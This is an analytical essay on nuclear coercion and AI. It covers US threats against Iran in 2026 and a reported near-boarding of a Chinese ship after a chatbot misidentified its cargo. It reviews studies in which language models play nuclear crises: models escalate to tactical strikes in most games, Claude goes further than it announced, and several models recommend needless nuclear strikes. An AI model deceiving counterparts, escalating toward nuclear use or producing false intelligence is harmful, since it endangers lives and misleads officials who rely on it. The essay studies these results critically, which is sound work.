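Iran's leaders can hardly doubt that the United States can carry out its threats. In late November Trump named his next target, Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near the Natanz enrichment plant, and said he could name it because Iran could do nothing about it, according to Sky News Arabia's *عراقجي*. Iran's leaders may have been less sure that he would act by a given date. He had let several deadlines pass in March, but in June 2025 he had struck during the two weeks he had supposedly set aside to think. A target that learns from both episodes will give the next deadline little weight and still worry about an attack before it.

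It is also unclear what Iran would get for complying. Araghchi has complained that an agreement might be "violated two months later", and there are several precedents for his concern. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal while Iran was keeping to it. Israel and then the United States attacked in June 2025, when talks were scheduled. On 27 February 2026 Oman's foreign minister, the mediator, said that Iran had agreed not to stockpile enriched uranium, and the war began the next day. A mediator has reason to exaggerate progress, but Iranian officials knew what they had offered. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 4 December that those who claim to favour dialogue "attacked us three times", according to Hindustan Times' *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials as US seeks unified message* (2026).

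Even if Trump kept his word, Israel might not feel bound by it. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, came close to resuming strikes this autumn but dropped the idea when Washington would not support it, according to an Associated Press report that his office denied. Trump then said that new Israeli attacks "would certainly make sense" once Israel had formed its next government, as UNN's *Iran refuses to make concessions regarding the Strait of Hormuz* reported. That would make Israel a spoiler in Pauly's sense. By 1 December Trump was telling reporters, "We're not looking for an agreement in any way, shape or form." He may have said this to improve his bargaining position, but if he meant it, Iran would gain nothing by conceding.

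There are reasons to doubt Araghchi's complaint. Iran's attacks on shipping helped end the June ceasefire after three weeks, so American officials could make much the same complaint about Iran. The complaint would also be convenient for a government that wanted to keep its uranium for other reasons. Nobody outside Iran has published recordings of its leaders' private conversations, like those of Saddam Hussein, that would show whether they believe the complaint. Araghchi is also asking to return to the June memorandum, which would be odd if he thought an American signature was worthless.

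But he could consistently want the memorandum and distrust the Americans, because of the order in which the two sides were to make their concessions. Iran began selling oil as soon as Trump signed, and would have kept that money whatever happened later. Its own main concession, the uranium, was to come afterwards. This may also be why the two sides are stuck on where the uranium goes. The president needs only a signature to restore a sanction he has waived. Iran could enrich diluted uranium again, given time and working centrifuges, but it could not get back uranium that it had shipped abroad. Washington is asking for a permanent concession in return for a temporary one. Iran has responded by asking for an end to the sanctions and the blockade before talks start, which would require the United States to trust Iran instead.

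### The Chinese ship

The war also nearly involved China, a nuclear power, by mistake. In the spring of 2026 a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

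Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest to a chatbot, which combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial one. Officials told the network that the military has no single set of rules for checking AI-generated information before acting on it.

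*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. Like the other accounts, it relies on CNN for the facts, all of which come from four anonymous sources. One of them did say that the report "almost started a war". That is possible, but China would have had to respond to the boarding with force, and the United States would have had to respond in turn, over a ship far from either country's coast.

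In an earlier case, in 1993, the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it, but American officials gave the denial little weight because a guilty government would have denied it too. The dispute ended without fighting when, after weeks of argument, China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. The inspection found nothing, but the United States refused to apologise.

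An armed boarding in 2026 would have been harder to settle than the 1993 dispute, when the two governments had weeks to find out what was on the ship. In 2026 the aircraft took off before anyone had checked. If the ship was theirs and they had checked, Chinese leaders would have known that the accusation was false. They might have concluded that the Americans had invented it as a pretext to extend the blockade to China or to test how much China would tolerate. American commanders, holding what looked like solid intelligence, would have read an angry Chinese response as a sign of guilt. Neither side would have guessed that a chatbot was the cause. Shen Yi of Fudan University told Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, that the danger arises when speed comes before verification.

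## Experiments with people and with AI models: who backs down in a simulated crisis

Outsiders cannot know how Iran's leaders would have reacted if the American threats of 2026 had been more credible or had come with better assurances. Experiments can isolate the effects of such differences. Researchers describe the same crisis to different groups of people, changing one detail of the threat, or they record every move as AI models play both sides. But the participants risk nothing, so it is uncertain how well their choices predict those of a government that could lose its cities.

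### Handing the launch decision to a machine

A leader might make a suicidal nuclear threat more believable by letting a computer decide whether to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, argue that an automated launch system is an extreme way of tying one's hands, because a computer follows its program even if that would be catastrophic for the country that built it.

The nearest real example is a Soviet system called Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which may still be active in some form. Once Soviet leaders had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still reach the leadership. If it could not, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, who would decide whether to launch. Dead Hand covered only retaliation. Moscow also kept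 it secret during the Cold War, so it can't have made Soviet threats much more frightening.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested what would happen if a leader announced such a system and used it to protect a conquest. Their scenario is set in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. The table shows how the automated version changed people's answers.

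| | UK public, September 2023 | UK public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Belief that Russia would strike if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | Lower, but possibly by chance | About 9 points lower |
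| Belief that Russia would strike by accident | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first study, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% of those who read that he would decide himself. Overall support for crossing it changed less, staying between 42% and 47%. Much of the increase in strong opposition must therefore have come from people who would otherwise have been neutral or mildly opposed.

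The first study may have exaggerated the contrast by telling people that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, since a real system might let him override it. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the "rather than Putin" sentence for the second study. People still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

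The answers about accidents may explain why the automated threat was not more effective. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line, which is part of *q*, the chance of being struck after complying. In the first study, automation raised *p* by 12 points and this part of *q* by 13. Since the gap between them did not widen, automation should not have made backing down more attractive. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could still encourage a target to give in. That makes sense if the target expects Russia to switch the system off after the crisis.

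The Members of Parliament each read both versions, in random order. They thought a strike equally likely in both, yet they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought they could more easily justify a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented danger, which would lower *C*, the cost of conceding. The difference could also be due to chance. If automation affected none of the three ratings, the probability of at least one result this strong would still be about 6%.

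Respondents in all three studies also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. In a real crisis, the target would have to wonder whether the system existed, whether it was on and whether Putin could secretly turn it off. If the target saw only a one-in-four chance that the system was on, the 12-point rise in credibility would shrink to about three points, assuming the rise is proportional to that chance. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a challenger could demonstrate the system or stake its reputation on public statements about it, and they leave the effect of uncertainty to later research.

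Official promises make such a claim less believable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz had written that Russia had made no such pledge.

Leaders also have good reason not to build the machine. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. The system in the Estonia scenario relies on early warning, so it might have launched in response to that report. Dead Hand would not have, because it waited for actual explosions.

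### Nuclear crises between AI models

AI models can play through a whole crisis, unlike people answering a survey. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI cites a 2021 study in which heavily automated wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use. In 2024, researchers found that most of the language models they tested escalated in simulated conflicts.

The most detailed recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One country had 1,944 warheads, and the other had 347 but a much larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

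On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15% risk of an "accident" that made them one to three steps more extreme.

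Both sides made nuclear threats or signals in 95% of the games. At least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike, meaning one on a military target, also in 95%. This explains why King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reported nuclear threats in 95% of games, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported nuclear use in 95%. The figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high, because Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a tactical strike, so a model that only made the threat would still have passed the level of a strike.

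In 76% of the games, at least one side threatened the other's cities. There were three all-out nuclear attacks. Gemini chose one, and the other two resulted from accidents that escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
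| Games in which it reached the level of a tactical strike | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it threatened cities or went further | 64% | 36% | 29% |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It reached the level of a tactical strike in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of games without one, where it lost to every other model it played. In one game about the survival of its government, GPT-5.2 repeatedly made threats that went further than its actions, and Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into an all-out attack.

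Unlike ultimatums, these deadlines fixed when the game would end and the side with less territory would lose, so a model that was behind had nothing to gain by waiting. Its position resembled that of a declining state that must fight now or accept defeat later. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, some of them about national survival, so the deadline may not explain all of the change.

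Claude was more deceptive. It did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of force, but at higher levels it went further than announced in 60 to 70% of cases. Its opponents did not adapt, even though they could see its recent record.

No model surrendered or chose any of the seven milder concessions on the list. The nearest option that models chose was a promise to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they made 45 times, or 6.9% of the time. Payne classes this as the status quo and concludes that models reduced violence but never gave ground. In a real crisis, though, returning to those positions can be a major retreat, and it is roughly what Pakistan did at Kargil and the Soviet Union did in Cuba.

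Payne also concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. After 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", the opponent took a less forceful action on the next turn 27% of the time. But the paper does not report how often opponents eased off when nobody had threatened them, so we can't tell whether the threats made them more or less likely to do so. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, so the result mostly reflects the model that was worst at carrying out its threats.

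Actual nuclear strikes seem to have made the other side ease off even less often. The paper gives the rate as 18% in one place and 14% in another. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's short account of the study, gives 25%, but in the paper that is the rate for all nuclear-level actions, including signals and threats.

### Did the models escalate, or did the rules make them?

Payne's scoring system made conceding a poor move. A state that withdrew while its opponent advanced lost territory faster and earned no credit for the cities it had saved. It also could not make its withdrawal depend on the other side's, because both moved at once. In effect, the game made *C* large and left out most of *D*. The briefings also discouraged conceding. One said that backing down would drive allies to the rival's side, and another said that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction".

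*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the game rewarded aggression and forced sudden escalations on the players. It adds that the models still stopped short of a nuclear attack on cities in more than 95% of the games, which is correct if the accidents are left out.

But the rules cannot fully explain the results, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. In the scenario about alliances, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns against itself without going beyond the lowest level of nuclear signalling, even though one side was slowly losing.

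In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found more direct evidence that goals matter. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they had AI models play two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms.

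The second game is the most relevant to a sudden advantage, because a shift in the balance of weapons did not by itself lead to war. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they cannot say which difference mattered. They propose running one model through a single scenario a few hundred times while varying the goals and the format of the moves.

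The models' training may also explain their behavior. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that language models learn about nuclear crises from writers such as Schelling, who were mainly interested in threats and resolve. Far less has been written about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private meetings that are missing from the training data. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie did not test it. It also fits badly with the peaceful games at Livermore, unless models apply what they learned from these texts only when they are given a goal.

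Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a task with no winner. In each of 76 crises, the models advised a nuclear-armed state whether to do nothing, threaten force or use it, with either conventional or nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. But the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

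These rates are far lower than Payne's, partly because the two studies count differently. Jensen and colleagues count single answers, whereas Payne counts a game if either side launches a nuclear strike even once. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, with both players choosing each turn. If every choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of such games would include one. A 10% chance would raise that to 96%. The models in Payne's games were therefore probably more aggressive than those in the benchmark, but by much less than the gap between 95% and 2% suggests.

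The benchmark did not offer a concession either, since its mildest option was to refrain from escalating. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, models sometimes combined options or attached conditions. In all 14 arms control answers that rejected the listed options, the models proposed conditional cooperation. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban crisis with a conditional bargain, so leaving out that option may make models appear less likely to compromise than they are.

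*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a fictional country that was the only one with nuclear weapons. In one scenario, the country was already winning by a wide margin and would win without a strike. GPT-5.2 and three other models recommended a nuclear strike in all 30 English-language runs. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 40% of runs and Gemini Pro 3.1 in 53%.

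A state that has given up its means of resistance has to worry about this kind of unnecessary attack. But Touchent designed the prompt so that launching guaranteed victory at no risk, told the models that their leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians. Changing the language also had large effects. Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40% to zero when the prompt was in Japanese. In a separate test with an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

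### From players to leaders

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models behave like people by comparing six models with students at American universities in the same simulated crises. The simulations covered Taiwan, the Middle East, the Arctic and a wildfire. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, they did so 16% to 33% of the time.

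The students and models had three to six options for each decision, so random guessing would have matched the students' choices between 17% and 33% of the time. By the second round, the models matched them little more often than that. The models may not have been unusually aggressive, since both they and the students chose more severe actions as the crisis went on. We also can't tell from the study how much two groups of students would have disagreed with each other. Jensen and colleagues report that language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in an earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. Their own benchmark has no human answers for comparison.

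Panda and Reddie think it is a mistake to treat games between AI models as evidence about how people would fight a nuclear war. They think wargames are useful for showing how human players reason and argue under pressure, and the players can explain their reasoning afterwards. Payne hopes that models could stand in for people once researchers know where the two differ. Models and people seem to differ a great deal on nuclear weapons. Real governments have been through many nuclear crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, though he adds that people may just have been lucky.

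Surveys at least question people, but respondents have to imagine the fear. They spend a few minutes on the question and know that no missile will follow. The MPs' 39% is therefore a poor forecast of what a British prime minister would believe after days of briefings. The difference between responses to two versions of the same threat is more trustworthy, since the lack of danger affects both. The surveys also measured support for military action rather than a decision to take it. Public opinion can limit what a leader does, but a prime minister would also have to consider Britain's allies and its own nuclear weapons.

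The Estonia scenario is also closer to deterrence than to compellence, because Putin wants NATO to hold back. Schwartz and Horowitz note that it could count as either, since NATO would have to abandon a promise it had already made. No survey respondent had to consider handing over territory or weapons, so the results provide little evidence about whether an automated threat could extract such a concession.

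Model behaviour matters in its own right if officials ask models for advice, as the American analyst did about the Chinese ship. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times. The five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation.

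The answers also depended on the country. Averaged across the eight models, 31% of answers recommended a nuclear threat or strike when the state was North Korea, and 10% when it was the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. But a government that used such a model to predict an enemy's response to an ultimatum could mistakenly expect a nuclear threat from a state that was ready to bargain.

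## Could AI let one state disarm a nuclear-armed rival?

A state that can answer an attack with nuclear weapons can refuse most demands, even if it is weak in other ways. The United States has never been able to make North Korea stop building nuclear weapons, though North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% as many people. If AI let the leading state destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, or intercept them in flight, the leading state could demand far more.

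Writers on AI use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a leading state could reassure others, adds that the holder could keep this position indefinitely. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, uses a less demanding definition in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* A state has the advantage, in Pimpale's sense, if it can disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. A lead of a few months could meet this definition, but whether it does depends heavily on how many cities the state's government would accept losing.

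### Why some expect a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that AI could let one state disarm a nuclear-armed rival in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. Its owner could then find the quietest submarines, send mouse-sized drones to sabotage a rival's nuclear forces, and build thousands of interceptors for every missile the rival has. Aschenbrenner admits that "many frictions" could slow this down, but concludes that a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think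 tank IAPS, explains that a small lead could grow that fast because the first group to automate AI research would pull further ahead with each new system, and could also use its systems to interfere with rival projects.

Aschenbrenner models such a contest on the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the war is better evidence of how technology helps a state win by force than of how it strengthens a state's threats.

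In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues that disarming strikes have been out of reach mainly because they cost too much, and that AI could lower the cost without being superintelligent. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as its rival to keep up. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for each missile, building more interceptors would make sense.

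Much of the cost of making rockets and satellites is office work that AI could do. At two American launch companies, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending, and management, legal work and other overheads take another 21% or 22%. But even if AI did all of this for nothing, 31% to 51% of the cost would remain, so the companies' products would become only two to three times cheaper. Pimpale expects military hardware to become about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would also require big savings on parts and factory work. Such savings are possible, since a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand.

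### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar, which may be able to pick up a submarine's wake. Pimpale also suggests using satellites with laser pulses to find even stationary submarines up to 200 metres down, though only in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow the submarines once found.

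Winter-Levy thinks the oceans are too large and noisy for drones and sensors to track submarines reliably. The attacker would need an enormous number of drones, and some of its sensors would have to sit in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival could also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could ruin the attack.

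Cold War history partly supports the optimists. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters near Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean. According to Pimpale, the United States could follow almost all Soviet ballistic-missile submarines. Pimpale also reports that a secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. Winter-Levy says the Americans never came close enough to attempt a disarming strike. Even so, a nuclear power's best-hidden weapons can be vulnerable for years before it adapts.

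Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, which can hide in tunnels and move at night or under cloud. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines, because the United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. Even an approximate location is useful to an attacker that plans to use nuclear weapons. If AI narrows a truck's possible position from a circle with a 10-kilometre radius to one with a 1-kilometre radius, the attacker has to cover only a hundredth of the area. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) conclude that several new technologies together could make it possible to track submarines, mobile launchers and bombers persistently.

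A defender can respond cheaply, and without advanced AI, by hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks or driving the real ones faster. Edward Geist of RAND goes further in his 2023 book *Deterrence under uncertainty*, arguing that combining many uncertain signals may be beyond any computer and that AI could help the side that is trying to deceive. According to the Arms Control Association's review of the book, he was answering experts such as Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, who had warned that sensors everywhere and automated analysis were making retaliatory forces vulnerable. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist. A problem that no computer can solve perfectly may still have good approximate solutions, so Geist's argument is strongest if the attacker needs a near-perfect one.

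### Stopping the missiles or the order to fire

An attacker with good missile defences does not have to destroy every weapon on the ground. The United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of a hit. Pimpale thinks AI could make it affordable to put about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. By contrast, Winter-Levy says Washington has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

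Aschenbrenner points out that Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of the 300 missiles in an Iranian attack. That rate would still let three missiles through, which is a minor problem with ordinary explosives but a catastrophe if they carry nuclear warheads. Long-range missiles also travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, can come from any direction and can release decoys that are much cheaper than interceptors.

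Even a perfect missile defence might not protect an attacker from nuclear retaliation. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that a state facing such a defence would find other ways to deliver its bombs. It could smuggle small ones into the attacker's cities or hide them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, a state could keep its missile submarines in a large lake such as Baikal or Superior, out of reach of enemy navies.

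The attacker could instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Missiles fired from submarines near the target's coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 to assess the warning and give the order, by Pimpale's estimate. A cyberattack on the early-warning system could add to the delay. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, and the hardest to assess. An attacker could not test its software on the real network without appearing to start a war.

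Disabling a rival's nuclear command network would be difficult, and it might not prevent retaliation. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and the American network has more than 150 systems. Britain's submarines carry a letter from the prime minister telling their commanders what to do if the country has been destroyed, and Russia may still have Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to retaliate if the leadership is killed. Fearon adds that a network would be disabled only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before it recovered.

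### What a 99% success rate leaves

Suppose the target has 200 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, two weapons survive. The chance that none survive is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the arsenal, the accuracy of the attack and the quality of missile defence.

| Target's weapons | Chance of destroying each | Share of survivors that missile defence stops | Weapons that get through, on average | Chance that none gets through |
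|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99% | 0 | 2 | 13% |
| 400 | 99% | 0 | 4 | 2% |
| 200 | 97% | 0 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 200 | 99.95% | 0 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 200 | 99% | 90% | 0.2 | 82% |

The target can almost eliminate the chance of a perfect strike with modest countermeasures, such as doubling its arsenal or using decoys to cut the attacker's accuracy by two percentage points. But missile defence helps the attacker just as much, which is why Pimpale's scheme depends on it.

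In reality the weapons' fates would be correlated. If the 200 weapons sit in ten groups of 20, and each group either survives or is destroyed as a whole, the chance that none survives rises to 90%. In the other 10% of cases, at least 20 survive. A single mistake could also spoil the whole attack. If there is a 20% chance that the target has found a way to fool the attacker's sensors, the attack has at most an 80% chance of destroying every weapon, however accurate its missiles are.

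Nobody could measure these probabilities beforehand. Fearon doubts that even superintelligent AI could reliably estimate the odds for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic test. To be 95% confident of the 99.95% probability in the table, an engineer would need to see about 6,000 successes in a row. Simulations could help, but they would leave out whatever the target had hidden.

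*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable the prize must be to justify a first strike. If *π* is the chance of disarming the rival completely, *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails and *I* the cost of mounting it, the prize must be worth at least

[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] ÷ *π*.

Leaving *I* aside, if a strike has a 13% chance of success, the prize must be worth more than six times the damage from retaliation. At 82%, it must be worth only about 22% of that damage. The formula treats all retaliation as equally bad, so it overstates the threshold for a government that would accept losing a city or two.

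### Can the target adapt in time?

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI gives one state an advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Nuclear forces usually change slowly. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, note that builders began the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines in 2020 and should finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. In a thought experiment in an OpenAI paper, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of the 12 planned submarines went to sea, sensing technology would be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. AI might also help make submarines quieter, but the example shows how quickly a design could become obsolete.

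Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to develop a disarming capability. The rival could build more silos, submarines and launchers, but each might cost more to build than it cost the leader to defeat. The leader could also respond faster to each new countermeasure. Generous and colleagues, at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, would rather prepare many different ways to retaliate than try to fix every weakness in the existing ones. They concede that this could start a destabilising arms race.

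But the leader faces delays too, because it has to build any new weapons and, as Fearon notes, its armed forces then have to learn to use them. In Pimpale's analysis, the attacker needs vast numbers of satellites and interceptors, while the defender can build decoys and tunnels relatively quickly. The defender therefore has a good chance of keeping up if the leader must build new hardware, but less chance if a sudden improvement in software lets the leader find the defender's weapons with sensors it already has.

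The fastest countermeasure is launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors detect an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. It needs little new equipment if a state already has early-warning sensors, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect states that fear losing their weapons to move towards hair-trigger alert and to take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the Texas National Security Review, suggests that such states might also let lower-level commanders launch missiles, and would be more likely to use AI dangerously in their own nuclear systems.

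AI could affect deterrence even without giving a state a working ability to disarm its rival. A 2018 RAND report warned that even a modest improvement in combining data about enemy missiles might substantially undermine a state's sense of security, according to Government Executive (2018). Geist doubts that AI will make retaliatory forces vulnerable but still thinks it could have a huge effect on deterrence.

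### What each kind of lead could win

If AI gave a state overwhelming conventional forces but its rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, resolve would still matter at least as much as battlefield strength. Fearon expects AI to help mainly in conflicts over marginal territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A nuclear-armed target might therefore give up a disputed island or some recently seized border posts, as conventional options theory would also predict. It would probably refuse to hand over a core province, replace its government or disarm. The outcome of a dispute over Taiwan would be much harder to predict than one over a remote island, because Beijing and Washington both care a great deal about Taiwan.

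Fearon also doubts that AI would favour the attacker in a conventional war, since advancing troops have to cross open ground while better sensors and weapons search for them. AI could still favour an attacker that can disable its enemy's communications while protecting its own, at least for a short time.

The ability to partly disarm a rival revives the dispute between Jervis and Kroenig over nuclear superiority. Suppose an attack could destroy all but 30 of a rival's 300 warheads. Most academic specialists would side with Jervis and expect little extra leverage. But Winter-Levy notes that American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If the rival believes that the challenger thinks this way, it will take the challenger's threats more seriously. It might then make concessions it would have refused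 before, such as withdrawing troops from a third country or abandoning an ally it cares about only moderately.

The target would have strong reasons to refuse demands about its remaining weapons. If it admitted inspectors to its missile bases or scrapped some of its submarines, it could turn the challenger's partial ability to disarm it into a complete one. Partial ability is also dangerous in a crisis, because the target may fire first if it expects to lose its weapons. Fearon considers such mutual fear a more likely cause of nuclear war than a premeditated first strike.

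A challenger with a full decisive strategic advantage could demand almost anything that left the target's rulers and people alive. The target might agree to give up its nuclear weapons, close its AI projects and accept permanent inspections, because it could no longer retaliate against an attack. For the same reason, it would have only the challenger's word that it would be safe afterwards. *Demonstrating Restraint* therefore discusses ways to make such a promise believable, including writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that govern AI models.

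Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Winter-Levy adds that leaders may be unwilling to use such an advantage, as the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 suggests, and that the United States failed to impose its political preferences in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite far better technology. Aschenbrenner, however, expects superintelligence to supply robotic police and mass surveillance as well as weapons, which would make it much easier to control a defeated country. Past occupations may therefore be a poor guide to what a state with superintelligence could do, but a state that had only better missiles and sensors would still struggle to control a country it had defeated.

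### The problem of revealing a secret capability

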